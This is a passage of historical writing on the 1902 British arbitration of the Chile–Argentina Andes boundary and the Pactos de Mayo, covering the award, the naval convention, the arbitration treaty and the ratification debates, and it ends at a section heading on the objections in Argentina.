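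Moreno left these sittings convinced that speeches would not win the case, and he asked permission to submit written statements. The tribunal agreed, but nobody set a timetable. Argentina delivered two volumes in May 1900. In June the tribunal decided it could do nothing until it had the whole Argentine case, and it did not meet again for twenty-five months. Argentina delivered two more volumes in August and was still sending maps in November 1901. Printing trouble in Paris then delayed Chile's reply, which arrived in late January 1902.

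Argentina's central claim, in its *Argentine-Chilian Boundary* (1900), was that the treaties had already placed the border on the summit of the Andes. On this view, the arbitrator only had to determine which of the experts' proposed landmarks lay on the main chain, not choose a rule for drawing the border, and only land within the mountains could be in dispute. The argument would have ruled out most of Chile's southern line, which ran over low ground to the east, but it depended on the Andes having a main chain to follow.

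Chile argued in its *Statement of Chile in Reply to Argentine Report* (1901) that only a water divide could satisfy the treaty and the protocol, so every river that reached the Pacific on the Chilean coast belonged to Chile from source to mouth. This argument required the tribunal to accept that a border "in the Cordillera" could leave the mountains for long distances.

The two delegations also campaigned outside the tribunal. In the month of the hearings, Moreno lectured on Patagonia to the Royal Geographical Society, of which Holdich was a vice-president. When Hans Steffen, a German geographer working for Chile, spoke there in March 1900, another vice-president who favoured Argentina dismissed his account of the mountains and rivers as mistaken. Both sides also published pamphlets, and Gana later sent Santiago a bill for propaganda in the British press.

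### Trouble on the ground

While the volumes went back and forth, each government was strengthening its position in the disputed territory. Argentine soldiers settled near Lake Lácar, and when Chile complained, Argentina pointed to the land that Chile had been granting to settlers at Last Hope Inlet, in the far south, since 1893. In 1901 the Argentines discovered that Chile was cutting paths through the mountains. Chile said its surveyors needed them because the wet, steep western side of the Andes was otherwise almost impossible to cross. Argentina feared that Chilean soldiers would use the paths.

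This quarrel helped bring the two countries close to war in December 1901 and also revived the tribunal. The British chargé d'affaires in Santiago reported that Chile was willing to restore the situation of 1898. On 26 December, before anyone from the tribunal had seen the Andes, Ardagh, one of its three judges, wrote a memorandum for the Foreign Office. According to Jara Fernández and Mancilla González's summary, he thought a political compromise almost preferable to the risk of war and considered a visit to the disputed area essential.

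Chile's new president, Germán Riesco, had a similar idea. In January 1902 he had a member of Congress privately approach the Italian and German ministers in Santiago. He wanted them to tell Buenos Aires and the arbitrator that Chile would accept wider powers for the arbitrator, who could then quickly impose a compromise line with compensation for both sides. It is unclear whether the message reached the tribunal.

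### Holdich's survey

The Foreign Office sent Holdich to South America that same month to gather information. It also hoped that the presence of a British commission would discourage further incursions. Holdich sailed from Southampton on 31 January with three captains and his son, who acted as secretary. He met both presidents and found them equally anxious for him to succeed. One of the captains, Bertrand Dickson, went to the San Francisco Pass and then to Lake Lácar, while Holdich took a ship from Valparaíso to the far south and worked his way back up the coast.

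On 3 April he sent the tribunal his first findings. He found the Argentine maps more accurate than the Chilean ones but thought Argentina's claim at Last Hope Inlet excessive. More seriously for Argentina, he reported that the mountains had no main chain. Countless ranges ran at awkward angles, and the highest summits might be anywhere. He concluded that "there is no continuous cordillera" on either country's line.

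Steffen, who accompanied Holdich for Chile, wrote to the Chilean foreign minister on 1 May that Holdich was now giving more weight to who occupied the land. Steffen was writing from the colony of 16 de Octubre, whose mostly Welsh settlers lived under Argentine rule. Their valley drained to the Pacific, so Argentina would lose the colony under Chile's reading of the border. Holdich asked the settlers about their nationality, the roads they used, where they bought their supplies, who had issued their land titles and what they had built. These questions went beyond the commission's formal task, because it had been instructed not to take evidence about the dispute. Steffen worked for Chile, but he had no obvious reason to invent an interest in settlement that was likely to favour Argentina.

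Holdich was still in South America when Chile and Argentina signed the Pactos de Mayo on 28 May 1902. The two countries had chosen an arbitrator, argued their cases and received his surveyors, but he had not yet decided where the border would run. They therefore agreed to limit their navies, and to ask Britain to mark the border on the ground, without knowing how much land either would get. Each could still have lost nearly everything it claimed. The naval convention depended on each government trusting the arbitrator to give a decision and the other side to obey it.

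The pacts also made the tribunal's work easier. Holdich considered 1902 a very favourable moment for an award because the two countries had just signed the pacts, and he warned the Foreign Office that delay could endanger the arbitration. Argentina's last written argument, *A Short Reply to the Chilian Statement* (1902), cited the May agreements and both governments' wish to end the dispute quickly.

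Holdich reached London on 26 July. On 1 August he described a proposed border aloud to his two colleagues, who had no maps of it yet but agreed to it after some discussion. The tribunal appears to have dealt with Argentina's short reply only after this meeting. If so, the final round of written argument came too late to affect the line. The remaining work was mainly drawing maps and drafting a report, which the three men signed on 19 November. Edward VII gave the award the next day.

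### The award of 20 November 1902

The tribunal found that the treaty did not fit the ground, so it refused to rule on either country's reading. In its report, which the United Nations reprints with the award, it described its task as finding the line between the two countries' extreme claims that best expressed the purpose of the treaties.

The tribunal drew the southern border largely by choosing points where it would cross the rivers. From each crossing, the line climbs the ridges on both sides, following the local divide between streams that join the river above the crossing and those that join it below. This line is as easy to trace as the continental divide Chile wanted, but the tribunal could move it east or west by choosing a different crossing. On the Palena, the tribunal put the crossing opposite the mouth of the Encuentro, a tributary, giving Argentina the valley upstream and Chile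 the valley downstream.

Almost all the river basins in the table drain to the Pacific, so Chile had claimed the whole of each.

| Area | To Argentina | To Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Lácar | The lake and its basin | The valley below the crossing on the River Huahum |
| Rivers Manso, Puelo, Futaleufú, Palena and Pico | Upper basins, including the colony of 16 de Octubre | Lower basins |
| River Cisnes | – | The whole basin |
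| River Aisén | A tract at the head of the southern branch, with the Koslowsky settlement | The rest of the basin |
| Lakes Buenos Aires, Pueyrredón and San Martín | Eastern parts | Western parts |
| Last Hope Inlet | Land to the east, near Cerro Palique | The inlet and most of the land around it |

In the north, the line started at the existing pillar on the San Francisco Pass and followed the water divide to Tres Cruces mountain.

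Chile received 54,255 square kilometres of the disputed land and Argentina 39,915, or about 58 and 42 per cent. Luis Riso Patrón, an engineer at the Chilean legation, measured these areas on a map within a week of the award. The Buenos Aires newspaper *La Prensa* gave figures in square leagues with almost the same proportions. Area is a poor measure of what each country gained, because much of Chile's share was mountain and Argentina's included many of the best valleys.

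Jara Fernández and Mancilla González conclude that the arbitrator based the border mainly on occupation. The evidence supports this well for places where people were living. Argentina kept Lake Lácar, where it had founded the town of San Martín de los Andes in 1898, as well as 16 de Octubre and Koslowsky, while Chile kept most of Last Hope Inlet. There the tribunal stated that the line should respect existing claims as far as possible. But it did not make this a general rule, and occupation cannot explain the line through country that hardly anyone had settled. The Santiago newspaper *El Mercurio* thought the tribunal had also followed a second principle, that Chile should keep as much of the navigable rivers as possible.

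The award was easier to defend on practical grounds than on legal ones. The two governments had asked Britain to apply the treaty and the protocol, and Domínguez had written in 1898 that it should apply them strictly. It is hard to believe that the negotiators of 1881 intended anything like the crossing on the Palena. Eduardo Phillips, a former Chilean official who had worked on the case in London, complained with some justification that the arbitrator had not used the criteria the parties agreed in 1896. But a strict ruling for either side would have given one country nearly all the disputed land, and both had begun the year preparing for war.

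### Reception and marking

Newspapers and politicians in each country complained that the other had done better. *La Prensa* considered the award favourable to Chile and printed maps showing how much territory Chile had gained since 1810. Phillips called the result disastrous. Aníbal Contreras, an engineer who had worked on the border at Last Hope Inlet, agreed that Chile had lost the best valleys, but thought direct negotiation with Argentina would have produced a similar or worse result.

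The sharpest criticism in the Chilean Congress came from a small group of nationalist deputies. In December 1902 Ramón Serrano Montaner and Gonzalo Bulnes argued that the 40,000 square kilometres given to Argentina had always been Chilean. They also predicted that Argentina would one day want to follow its new valleys to the Pacific, and that the divided lakes would cause fresh disputes. They accepted that the arbitrator had meant to bring peace, and they did not persuade Congress to resist the award. Most deputies supported Riesco, who thought it was the best Chile could have expected. The government published the award in the official gazette on 17 January 1903.

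The tribunal had recommended that British officers be present when the two countries marked the border in the coming southern summer. Holdich returned early in 1903 with a party of officers, who set up posts along the line. They had to identify many of the rivers and peaks for themselves, because the tribunal had given only approximate latitudes and longitudes. South of the Palena, the tribunal's description of the border did not match the terrain well, and in the 1960s Chile and Argentina went back to arbitration over that stretch.

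## How Britain, the lenders and the two presidents reached a bargain

### The war scare of late 1901

Germán Riesco became president of Chile on 18 September 1901, after Errázuriz died. By December Chile and Argentina were again close to war, partly because of the quarrel over Chile's paths through the disputed mountains. In *Un centenario*, Páramo de Isleño blames incidents on the southern border for the return of the arms race that year.

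Both armies talked openly about how many men they could equip. In November Argentina's war minister, General Riccheri, said he had weapons for 300,000 soldiers, which helped his case for compulsory military service. Körner, the head of the Chilean general staff, claimed to have enough for 150,000. By the end of December both governments were also buying warships again.

Chile eased the quarrel over the paths by being willing to restore the situation of 1898, which meant giving up any advantage it had gained on the ground since then. But this concession did not address the warships. According to Lacoste, Chile's Congress secretly voted the £3,000,000 for arms in January, and about a month later the government signed contracts with the British firms Armstrong and Vickers for its two battleships, to be ready in eighteen months.

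The delivery dates gave both sides a reason to bargain quickly. By Lacoste's count, which covers only cruisers and battleships, Chile had 42,840 tons in service in May 1902 and Argentina had 38,990, but Chilean officers thought the Argentine fleet was stronger because its armoured ships were newer. The *Rivadavia* and *Moreno*, the cruisers Argentina had ordered in December, would put Argentina ahead by about 11,500 tons in 1903, and the two battleships would put Chile ahead by about 12,000 tons in 1904. A government that expected to fall behind might be tempted to fight first, as Chile's envoy had pointed out in 1898. But before the first of the four ships arrived, each country could agree to give up its future lead if the other did the same.

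### What the race had cost

Chile was in poor shape to pay for its new battleships. The president's son, Germán Riesco, writes in *Presidencia de Riesco* (1950) that a monetary crisis in 1898 had left the country poor and that the armed peace kept it from recovering. Drought destroyed the wheat harvest in 1900, so Chile had to import grain and flour the next year. In July 1901 an arbitral tribunal in Lausanne ruled on the claims of Peru's creditors, and Chile had to pay the French government a large sum in sterling. The younger Riesco admits that a son makes a poor historian of his father, and he had some reason to make the situation his father inherited look bleak. But he also reports that the government spent 120 million pesos in 1901, or about £7.5 million at a little over 15 pence to the peso. The £3 million for arms was about two-fifths of that.

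The usual figures for Argentina come from the historians Jonathan Grant and William Sater. The government bought ships worth £4,534,800 between 1890 and 1898, largely with foreign loans. It could still borrow despite its part in the crisis of 1890, when losses on Argentine securities nearly ruined the London bank Baring Brothers. By 1896 its foreign debt had reached 421 million gold pesos, or about £84 million at the official rate of 5.04 gold pesos to the pound. The ships cost about a twentieth of that amount, so most of the debt must have had other causes.

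That sum leaves out the army and the cruisers of 1901. Carlos Pellegrini, a senator and former president, estimated in 1901 that Argentina had spent 100 million pesos on arms. Lacoste, who cites the estimate, does not specify whether Pellegrini meant gold or paper pesos. The total would be about £20 million in gold pesos but less than £9 million in paper pesos.

Chile had borrowed £2 million to buy weapons from Krupp, the German gunmaker. The same historians say that this loan and Chile's other debts led banks to stop lending to it until it settled its quarrel with Argentina. The government used part of its gold reserve to pay for the battleships, which is consistent with its being unable to borrow.

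Other evidence suggests that lenders had made credit very expensive but had not cut it off. William Paine Lord, the American minister in Buenos Aires, reported to Washington in 1902 that neither country could raise a foreign loan without paying high interest and giving guarantees. Both had large debts and budget deficits, and Lord thought they had little room to raise taxes because they already taxed almost everything to the limit. He also described slow business, scarce jobs and frequent bankruptcies. Lord was well placed to judge Argentina, but he probably knew less about Chile. *Argentina*, by Dugini de De Cándido, cites the Madrid newspaper *El Nacional*, which printed a telegram from London saying that Chile had arranged a loan of 62.5 million pesos for war material. That would have been nearly £4 million, more than Congress had authorised, so the telegram may have been only a rumour.

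Lord and Roca both said the race ended because it had damaged the two countries' credit. Roca joked that if war came, the Chileans would end up naked and the Argentines in their underclothes.

### The bankers and the peace party

Argentine and Chilean go-betweens were working for peace before the formal talks began. Páramo de Isleño names the Argentine banker Ernesto Tornquist and the Chilean politician Jorge Huneeus, along with British diplomats. Tornquist had access to both Roca and the London money market. His March 1902 cable about Argentina's two planned battleships was useful to an investor and gave London a reason to act before Argentina signed another contract.

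British investors had put large sums into railways in the region. Lacoste argues that this gave them an interest in peace, and that British diplomats pressed both foreign ministries as hard as they could. The passage has no references, so it is better evidence of what the investors stood to lose than of what they did.

The merchants of Valparaíso also had reason to want peace. The younger Riesco calls the port the real economic capital of Chile. The big banks had their head offices there, traders dealt in nitrate and foreign exchange, and people heard a lot of English in the streets. A war at sea would have threatened this business. Presumably the merchants told the government so, but their interest in peace does not show that they organised a campaign for it.

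Lenders could also offer new capital once the two countries had settled. Three days after the signing, The Spectator (1902), a London weekly, wrote that both governments hoped to attract English and French capital and begin large public works. It expected the truce to last many years because it believed South America's demand for capital was unlimited. It was less sure of Chile, where German officers had just reorganised the army and might feel their work had been wasted.

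Both presidents also had to deal with opponents at home. In Argentina, Estanislao Zeballos campaigned for a hard line in the newspaper *La Prensa*. Like other Argentine nationalists, he believed that Chile would become a permanent threat if it kept the nitrate provinces. Former president Bartolomé Mitre and his newspaper *La Nación* called for calm, and Lacoste describes the British minister in Buenos Aires as their decisive ally. In Chile, Congress had left the president little power over domestic affairs since the civil war. But party leaders took less interest in foreign policy, so Riesco had more freedom to negotiate with Argentina than to act on domestic matters.

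### Terry goes to Santiago

On 14 March 1902 Roca's government appointed José Antonio Terry to replace Epifanio Portela as its minister in Santiago. Amancio Alcorta, the Argentine foreign minister, gave Terry some of his instructions in writing and some orally. Dugini de De Cándido quotes an account of the written instructions, but it is addressed to a later minister and refers to his predecessor, so the wording may not be Alcorta's own.

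According to this account, Argentina had always wanted peace and had armed only because Chile did. The armed peace had to end, but Chile would have to make the first move towards disarmament. The two governments could improve matters with a general arbitration treaty and an agreement to limit arms. Yet Alcorta apparently expected little from either, since war would cancel an arbitration treaty and disarmament offered no guarantees. His main worry was Chile's unresolved disputes with Peru and Bolivia. If Chile used a settlement with them to become more powerful, Argentina would be in serious danger. Argentina therefore had to go on arming, and could not ignore Chilean conquests even though it was not a party to the disputes.

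Alcorta told Terry in person to report everything he observed, not to commit himself and not to start talks on disarmament. He also told Terry to propose from Santiago whatever he thought useful. Terry could therefore suggest almost anything except a naval agreement, but he signed one ten weeks after his appointment.

Alcorta's two remedies, arms limits and arbitration, were already familiar from European diplomacy. In August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had invited the powers to a peace conference, and his delegates proposed both when it met at The Hague in 1899. France refused to limit its arms while Germany held Alsace and Lorraine, and Germany opposed compulsory arbitration. Lacoste presents the Pactos de Mayo as a plan that failed in Europe but succeeded in South America. The plans were similar, and educated people in both capitals would have known of the conference. But Chile and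 Argentina had been writing arbitration into their agreements long before the tsar proposed it, so the conference is more likely to have influenced the naval convention than the arbitration treaty.

Terry met Riesco on 26 April, and Dugini de De Cándido writes that they agreed on the bases of the pacts at this first meeting. Terry spent another month working out the details with José Francisco Vergara Donoso, the Chilean foreign minister. Gerard Lowther, the British minister in Santiago, also took part in the talks. Alcorta died on 5 May. Joaquín V. González, the Argentine interior minister, temporarily took over the foreign ministry and left Terry's instructions unchanged.

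### What Britain did

The naval convention is the best document on Britain's role. Terry and Vergara Donoso wrote in its preamble that they had reached its terms through the "initiative and good offices" of the British government, and they named its representatives, Lowther in Chile and Sir William Barrington in Argentina. They did not claim that Britain had arbitrated the size of the fleets, and neither country had agreed to accept a British decision on it.

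But "initiative" suggests that Britain did more than carry messages, and that it first proposed the naval agreement or at least pressed the two governments to negotiate one. That would also explain how the talks got around Terry's instructions. Argentina wanted Chile to raise disarmament first, and Chile had no reason to seem to be asking for terms. If Lowther or Barrington made the proposal, both governments could respond to a friendly power without appearing weak. This is only an inference, but it fits both the preamble and the instructions.

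Terry and Vergara Donoso had some reason to be generous in their thanks, because Britain was about to decide their countries' border and they were naming it arbitrator of future disputes in another document they signed that day. But they did not thank Britain in the preliminary act or the arbitration treaty, where they could also have done so if they had only meant to flatter. Britain's documented part in the negotiation is therefore limited to the ships. It may also have helped with the rest, but the two men did not record it.

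Britain had reason to prevent a war, which would have disrupted its exports to both countries and its supply of their raw materials, and put British railway investments at risk. War would probably also have wrecked the border arbitration. The Foreign Office had known of the danger since at least December 1901, when Ardagh wrote his memorandum. Armstrong and Vickers had the opposite interest, because they had just won the contracts for Chile's battleships. The British government backed an agreement that halted those purchases, putting trade and investment ahead of two warship orders, though the yards could still hope for another buyer.

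People misunderstood Britain's part almost at once. *South American Republics* (1902), published in New Zealand's Evening Star on 1 October, attributed the arbitration treaty to Holdich's visit. But Holdich had come to study the border, and Alcorta had other reasons for including general arbitration in Terry's instructions. The encyclopedia article *May Pacts (1902)* credits Britain with convincing the two countries to negotiate, which is closer to the evidence.

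The Spectator thought that the United States must have played a considerable part too, although nobody had mentioned it. The U.S. State Department's *List of papers, with subjects of correspondence* gives little support to this guess. Under Argentina and Chile, it lists a dispatch of 3 June in which Lord sent home the texts of the agreements, and September reports from both capitals on the celebrations and the exchange of ratifications, but nothing about the negotiation itself. The department published only a selection of its correspondence, but the listed papers are what one would expect if the United States had only observed.

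### The exchange over Peru and Bolivia

The hardest part of the talks concerned Bolivia and Peru, which took no part in them. Chile had only a truce with Bolivia and no diplomatic relations with Peru. The younger Riesco complains that Argentina had made itself the guardian of both. Chile wanted to conclude its treaties with them without Argentine interference, an outcome that Alcorta's instructions warned against.

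Chile was also wary of promises that others might use to challenge the results of the war. When the first Pan-American conference recommended arbitration between American states in 1889, Chile did not sign, because of its disputes in the Pacific and with Argentina. In September 1900 politicians and writers met at San Marcos University in Lima to defend Peru's territorial claims. Hildebrando Fuentes, a professor there, urged students to campaign for the next conference, in Mexico, to take up the dispute with Chile. The campaign failed, but it showed that Peru was still looking for outside support.

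Terry proposed basing the agreement on respect for the territorial integrity of the countries involved and on general compulsory arbitration. The first principle was awkward for Chile because it still had no final title to Bolivia's former coast or to Tacna and Arica. An unqualified promise to respect its neighbours' territory could have given Argentina a reason to object to whatever settlement Chile reached with them.

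In mid-May the government in Buenos Aires sent Terry an argument for getting past the obstacle. Argentina had stayed neutral during the War of the Pacific without declaring its neutrality, so it did not need to declare it now and could state its general policy instead. This still left open whether Argentina would recognise the territory Chile had acquired or might yet acquire.

The two governments settled the matter with two statements in the preliminary act. Argentina said that it did not interfere in the internal affairs or external disputes of other nations. Chile said that it had no plans to expand its territory, except as a result of its present or future treaties. Neither statement named Peru or Bolivia. Argentina thus avoided formally approving Chile's conquests, and Chile obtained a promise that Argentina would stay out of its northern disputes.

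Chile had the better of this exchange. It promised not to take more land without a treaty, but the exception for future treaties covered the peace it wanted with Bolivia and any settlement with Peru over Tacna and Arica. Alcorta had feared that Chile would gain power through these settlements, and Argentina largely gave way on that point. In return, Argentina could hope to avoid paying for more ships, and it obtained an arbitration treaty with a neighbour it had come close to fighting several times.

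How much Argentina gave up depends on what it would otherwise have done. The historian Gustavo Ferrari, whom Páramo de Isleño cites, places the promise in a long Argentine tradition of staying out of the continent's quarrels. Roca and Mitre had kept to that tradition in 1879, and Roca was unlikely to go to war for Peru in 1902, so from his point of view he was giving up little. Zeballos and his allies thought Argentina was giving up its means of restraining Chile. Much of the promise's value to Chile was that Chile could invoke it against a less cautious Argentine government, and Zeballos did return to the foreign ministry in 1906.

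Terry and Vergara Donoso signed the four documents at the Chilean foreign ministry on 28 May, just over a month after Terry's first meeting with Riesco.

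## What the four instruments said, and the fight over ratifying them

### The preliminary act and the arbitration treaty

Terry and Vergara Donoso drew up the preliminary act as the minutes of a meeting at the Chilean foreign ministry, where each man stated his government's policy. In the Spanish text in *La paz chileno-arjentina* (Zegers, 1902), Terry spoke first, promising that Argentina would not interfere in other countries' affairs and denying that it planned to expand its territory. Vergara Donoso then promised that Chile would not expand except through its treaties. He added that the border question no longer endangered peace, because both countries were waiting for the British award.

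A statement of policy does not normally bind the next government, so the two men agreed that the minutes would be an integral part of the arbitration treaty. Argentina's promise to stay out of other countries' disputes therefore went to its Congress for approval, and Chile could invoke it for as long as the treaty lasted.

In the fifteen articles of the arbitration treaty, Chile and Argentina agreed to submit to arbitration every dispute they could not settle by negotiation, whatever its nature or cause. They excepted disputes that affected the "precepts of the Constitution" of either country. They did not define this exception or specify who would decide whether it applied, so a government trying to avoid arbitration might have stretched it. They also agreed not to reopen questions they had already settled for good, except to dispute whether a settlement was valid, what it meant or whether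 the other side had carried it out.

Chile and Argentina named the British government as arbitrator. If either country broke off friendly relations with Britain, the Swiss government would arbitrate instead. Normally the two governments would agree on the question to submit and on the arbitrator's powers. If they could not, either could apply alone, and the arbitrator would define the question and fix the time, place and procedure. The 1896 border agreement had a similar rule.

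The arbitrator had to follow international law unless the parties set special rules or authorised a compromise. The award had to give reasons and set a deadline for compliance. Neither side could appeal, but before the deadline the same arbitrator could revise an award based on a forged document or a factual error. The arbitrator could settle disputes about how to carry out the award, but had no means of enforcing it. The two governments left compliance to "the honour of the signatory nations". The treaty would last ten years from the exchange of ratifications, then renew for further ten-year terms unless one country gave notice at least six months before a term ended.

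### The naval convention

The naval convention had five articles. In the first, the two governments gave up the warships they had under construction and agreed to buy no others "for now". They also agreed to reduce their existing fleets and to go on negotiating until they reached a *discreta equivalencia*, or discreet equivalence (discreet in the sense of sensible or prudent). They gave no tonnage, number of ships or method of comparison, but they set a deadline of one year from the exchange of ratifications. Leaving the standard vague probably helped them sign within about a month of starting talks, while all four large ships on order were still in the yards.

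For five years, the second article, the notice clause, required each country to give the other eighteen months' notice before increasing its naval armaments. A government could give notice in the first year and add to its navy in the third. The other government would have time to respond, but this article gave it no right to stop the increase.

Even the length of the delay is unclear, because the article does not specify whether a navy increases when a government orders a ship or when the ship arrives. Chile had expected its two battleships eighteen months after signing the contracts. If only the arrival counted, a government could give notice on the day it ordered such a ship and face no delay.

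The clause was more useful against purchases of ready-built ships, like the two Argentine cruisers that had quickly changed the balance in 1898. With eighteen months' warning, a government could order its own ship and receive it at about the same time as its rival, so it had less reason to attack first.

Weapons for fortifying coasts and ports were exempt. Either country could buy any "floating machine" meant exclusively to defend those places, and the article gives submarines as an example. The exemption made sense after the Argentine manoeuvres of February 1902, in which small torpedo boats had threatened a blockading fleet. It let each country make itself harder to attack without adding much to its ability to attack the other. But it depended on a vessel's purpose, which its owner could describe as it liked.

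The two governments also agreed not to sell any ship they gave up under the convention to a country that had an unsettled dispute with either of them. This presumably mattered most to Chile, because Peru might otherwise have bought Argentine cruisers. To make it easier to find buyers for the unfinished ships, each government would extend the delivery dates by two months and send the shipyards instructions when it signed. They did not provide a way for either side to verify that the other was keeping the agreement.

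### The border act and the notes of May

In the fourth instrument, a single short paragraph, the two governments asked the arbitrator to appoint a commission to mark the border on the ground once he had decided where it ran. They wanted to avoid trouble over the marking, which earlier agreements had left to the two countries' own experts.

The ministers also exchanged two sets of notes. On 26 May Vergara Donoso asked that if Argentina used its right to send the tribunal another written argument, it do so without preventing an award that year. Terry agreed two days later. The statement Argentina sent to London in September was therefore short, and came with some further maps and photographs.

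The other exchange, on 28 May, concerned the naval convention. Vergara Donoso wrote that Chile understood the arbitrator would decide any differences over the reduction of the fleets, under the arbitration treaty signed that day. Terry replied that Argentina read the clause the same way, and described these as differences the foreign ministries could not settle directly within the year. Without this understanding, either government could have rejected every proposal until the deadline passed.

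The notes also gave Britain the power to decide what equivalence meant if the two governments failed to agree. Until then, Britain had only lent its good offices to the naval talks.

### The act of 10 July

Politicians in both countries soon objected to the pacts. On 10 July Terry and Vergara Donoso signed an explanatory act, which they said would dispel the "slight doubts" that had arisen. It made two substantive points.

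First, neither country had the right to interfere in how the other carried out its existing treaties, or any treaties that followed from them, or to take the matter to arbitration. This protected Chile's dealings with Peru and Bolivia. Second, the two countries could reach equivalence without selling ships. They could instead disarm them, keeping ownership but taking them out of active service, or use other means. This chiefly helped Argentina, where opponents in Buenos Aires feared losing the country's newer armoured cruisers.

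The second point ended with a statement of what each fleet was for. Chile would keep the ships it needed for its "natural defence and permanent destiny" in the Pacific, and Argentina those it needed for the same purposes in the Atlantic and the River Plate. The ministers were explaining how large each fleet should be, not drawing a border, though lawyers later argued over whether they had divided the oceans between the two countries.

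They also agreed to inform both Congresses of the act, since the pacts were still before them. But both Senates had already voted.

### The votes

| Date in 1902 | Chamber | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June | Chile, Senate | Unanimous, with 18 senators present |
| 27 June | Argentina, Senate | Approved, with one senator opposed |
| 30 July | Argentina, Deputies | 62–5 |
| 11 August | Chile, Deputies | 59–7 for the arbitration treaty, 53–13 for the naval convention |

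The day-by-day record of the Chilean debate comes from *La paz chileno-arjentina*, a pamphlet by supporters of the pacts. On 17 August three admirers of the politician Julio Zegers asked to republish his newspaper articles defending the pacts. They had collected 500 pesos in gifts of no more than five pesos each, so at least a hundred people must have contributed. Zegers put the pamphlet together himself and gave the money to a league for poor students.

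The pamphlet's chronicle portrays the opponents as obstructionists and includes several jokes at their expense. The deputies discussed the pacts themselves in secret, so the chronicle contains little about the arguments they made there. But it gives specific dates and votes, and the pamphlet also reprints the opponents' manifesto in full.

The Senate took eleven days to approve the pacts, while the Chamber of Deputies took fifty-one. Zegers blamed five or six members for the delay. He complained in the newspaper *El Ferrocarril* on 31 July that a minority abuses its right to debate when it prevents decisions, and he called for rules to let the majority close a discussion.

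The chronicle supports his complaint. On Sunday 10 August the chamber met at ten in the morning because twenty-one deputies had asked for a long sitting on the pacts. An opponent named Díaz proposed spending the sitting on Santiago's sewers and the regulation of insurance companies. Another, Daniel Rioseco, then spoke at length against bringing doctors from Europe to supervise hospital autopsies. That evening the chamber agreed to end the debate and vote the next day.

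The opponents also raised a serious point about procedure. The July act had changed the likely effect of the naval convention, which many people had assumed in May would require the country with the stronger fleet to sell ships. Chile's Senate had approved the convention three weeks before the act existed. On 5 August, Alfredo Irarrázaval proposed that the chamber treat the act as part of the convention and seek the Senate's agreement to it. Three days later another deputy, Rivas Vicuña, proposed waiting until the Senate had considered the act. The chamber voted 24–1 not to discuss his proposal in public.

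Sixty-six deputies took part in each final vote. If they were the same people, six of them accepted compulsory arbitration but rejected the limits on the navy. Concha, speaking for the Democratic party, said it accepted the pacts because they would bring progress and work for the people.

### The five dissenters and Julio Zegers

On 8 August *El Ferrocarril* published a manifesto by five deputies: Ramón Serrano Montaner, Irarrázaval, Eduardo Phillips, Rioseco and Gonzalo Bulnes. Zegers answered them in four articles published from 13 to 16 August, defending a decision that the chamber had already made.

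The five thought Chile had given up its long-standing opposition to compulsory arbitration. *Chile ha jurado odio eterno a la paz continental* (Tapia and Rubilar, 2021) traces this opposition to the Pan-American conference in Washington, where Argentina and Brazil proposed a general system of arbitration. In January 1890 Chile's delegates telegraphed the whole proposal to Santiago. They thought parts of it had been written expressly for use against Chile in its unsettled disputes with Peru and Bolivia.

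Chile refused compulsory arbitration again at the conference in Mexico in 1901–02. According to the five deputies, Chile had set up five legations in the Americas to find allies against compulsory arbitration, and its delegate Emilio Bello Codesido had called it a restriction on sovereignty. A few months later, Chile accepted compulsory arbitration with Argentina, which had led the other side in Mexico. The deputies expected Peru to demand the same treatment.

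Zegers replied that Chile had never rejected arbitration itself. It had refused to arbitrate every past, present and future dispute with every country, because Peru and Bolivia could then have used arbitration to recover what they had lost in war. He considered an agreement with one neighbour different, and pointed out that Chile and Argentina had agreed in 1881 to submit any dispute between them, whatever its cause, to a friendly power.

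The reminder about 1881 was his best argument, because it meant the new treaty mainly added a permanent arbitrator and a procedure. But his account of the Mexico conference is hard to reconcile with the words of the delegate, Bello Codesido, who had rejected compulsory arbitration in principle, not just as a system that included Peru. The five were right that Chile had changed its position, but that did not make the new position a mistake.

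Under Chile's constitution, only Congress could set the size of the armed forces each year. The five argued that the pacts transferred this power to Edward VII, and that Chile could no longer replace a ship's guns or improve its armour without arguing its case in London. They asked how a Congress near the end of its term could bind those elected in 1903 and 1906. They called the arrangement a thinly disguised protectorate, since Britain would also fix and mark the border and judge every dispute with Argentina, and British investors already held much of Chile's debt, coastal shipping and nitrate industry.

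Zegers answered that a country could not settle a dispute with an equal by its own laws, and that if negotiation failed, it had to choose between arbitration and war. He argued that a Congress did not surrender its sovereignty by approving a limit on armaments, because the approval was itself a sovereign act. He added that British investments in both countries gave Britain a reason to judge fairly.

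This left open the question about later Congresses, which the notice clause partly answered. A later Congress could still enlarge the navy without asking permission, as long as it gave eighteen months' notice. The deputies had more reason to worry about a British decision on equivalence, because the governments had not defined that standard. It is also unclear whether better guns on an old ship would have counted as an increase.

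On the northern disputes, the five warned that Argentina might use the arbitration treaty to bring the question of Tacna and Arica before the British king. The July act had already ruled this out in writing, so their argument depended on Argentina breaking its word, and they cited what they saw as its long record of broken agreements. Roca's signature did not reassure them, since a sudden change in Argentine politics could remove him from power.

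Their objection about Bolivia was stronger. The preliminary act protected expansion that resulted from Chile's treaties, but Chile had only a truce with Bolivia. If Bolivia ended the truce and refused to sign a peace, there would be no treaty for the exception to cover. Chile might then have to fight Bolivia while facing a stronger Argentine fleet.

Zegers claimed that in that case the state of war would revive, Chile could occupy more Bolivian territory, and Argentina would have to respect this. He was relying on his view of the general law of war as well as the pacts, so the five were right that the text had a gap. But he also made the simpler point, which was hard to answer, that under the pacts Argentina could no longer join Peru or Bolivia without breaking a promise.

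Both sides knew that nobody could force Argentina to obey an award. The five concluded that Chile needed a fleet strong enough to do so, and they objected that the convention left the two navies unequal. Zegers trusted honour and reputation to make Argentina comply. He cited the *Alabama* case, in which an arbitral tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain in 1872 to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage by Confederate warships from British ports. Britain paid, although its own arbitrator had refused to sign the award. Argentina, he wrote, had also accepted American awards against it in disputes with Brazil and Paraguay.

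Zegers overstated his case when he claimed to know of no country that had resisted an award. The United States had rejected the King of the Netherlands' 1831 decision on the border between Maine and British territory, arguing that he had proposed a compromise instead of choosing between the two claims. Chile and Argentina were also about to receive a compromise line.

Zegers also accused the five of breaking the secrecy of the debate by publishing their case before it ended. His complaint was fair under the chamber's decision to debate in secret, but without their manifesto the public would have heard little of the case against the pacts before the vote.

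### The objections in Argentina

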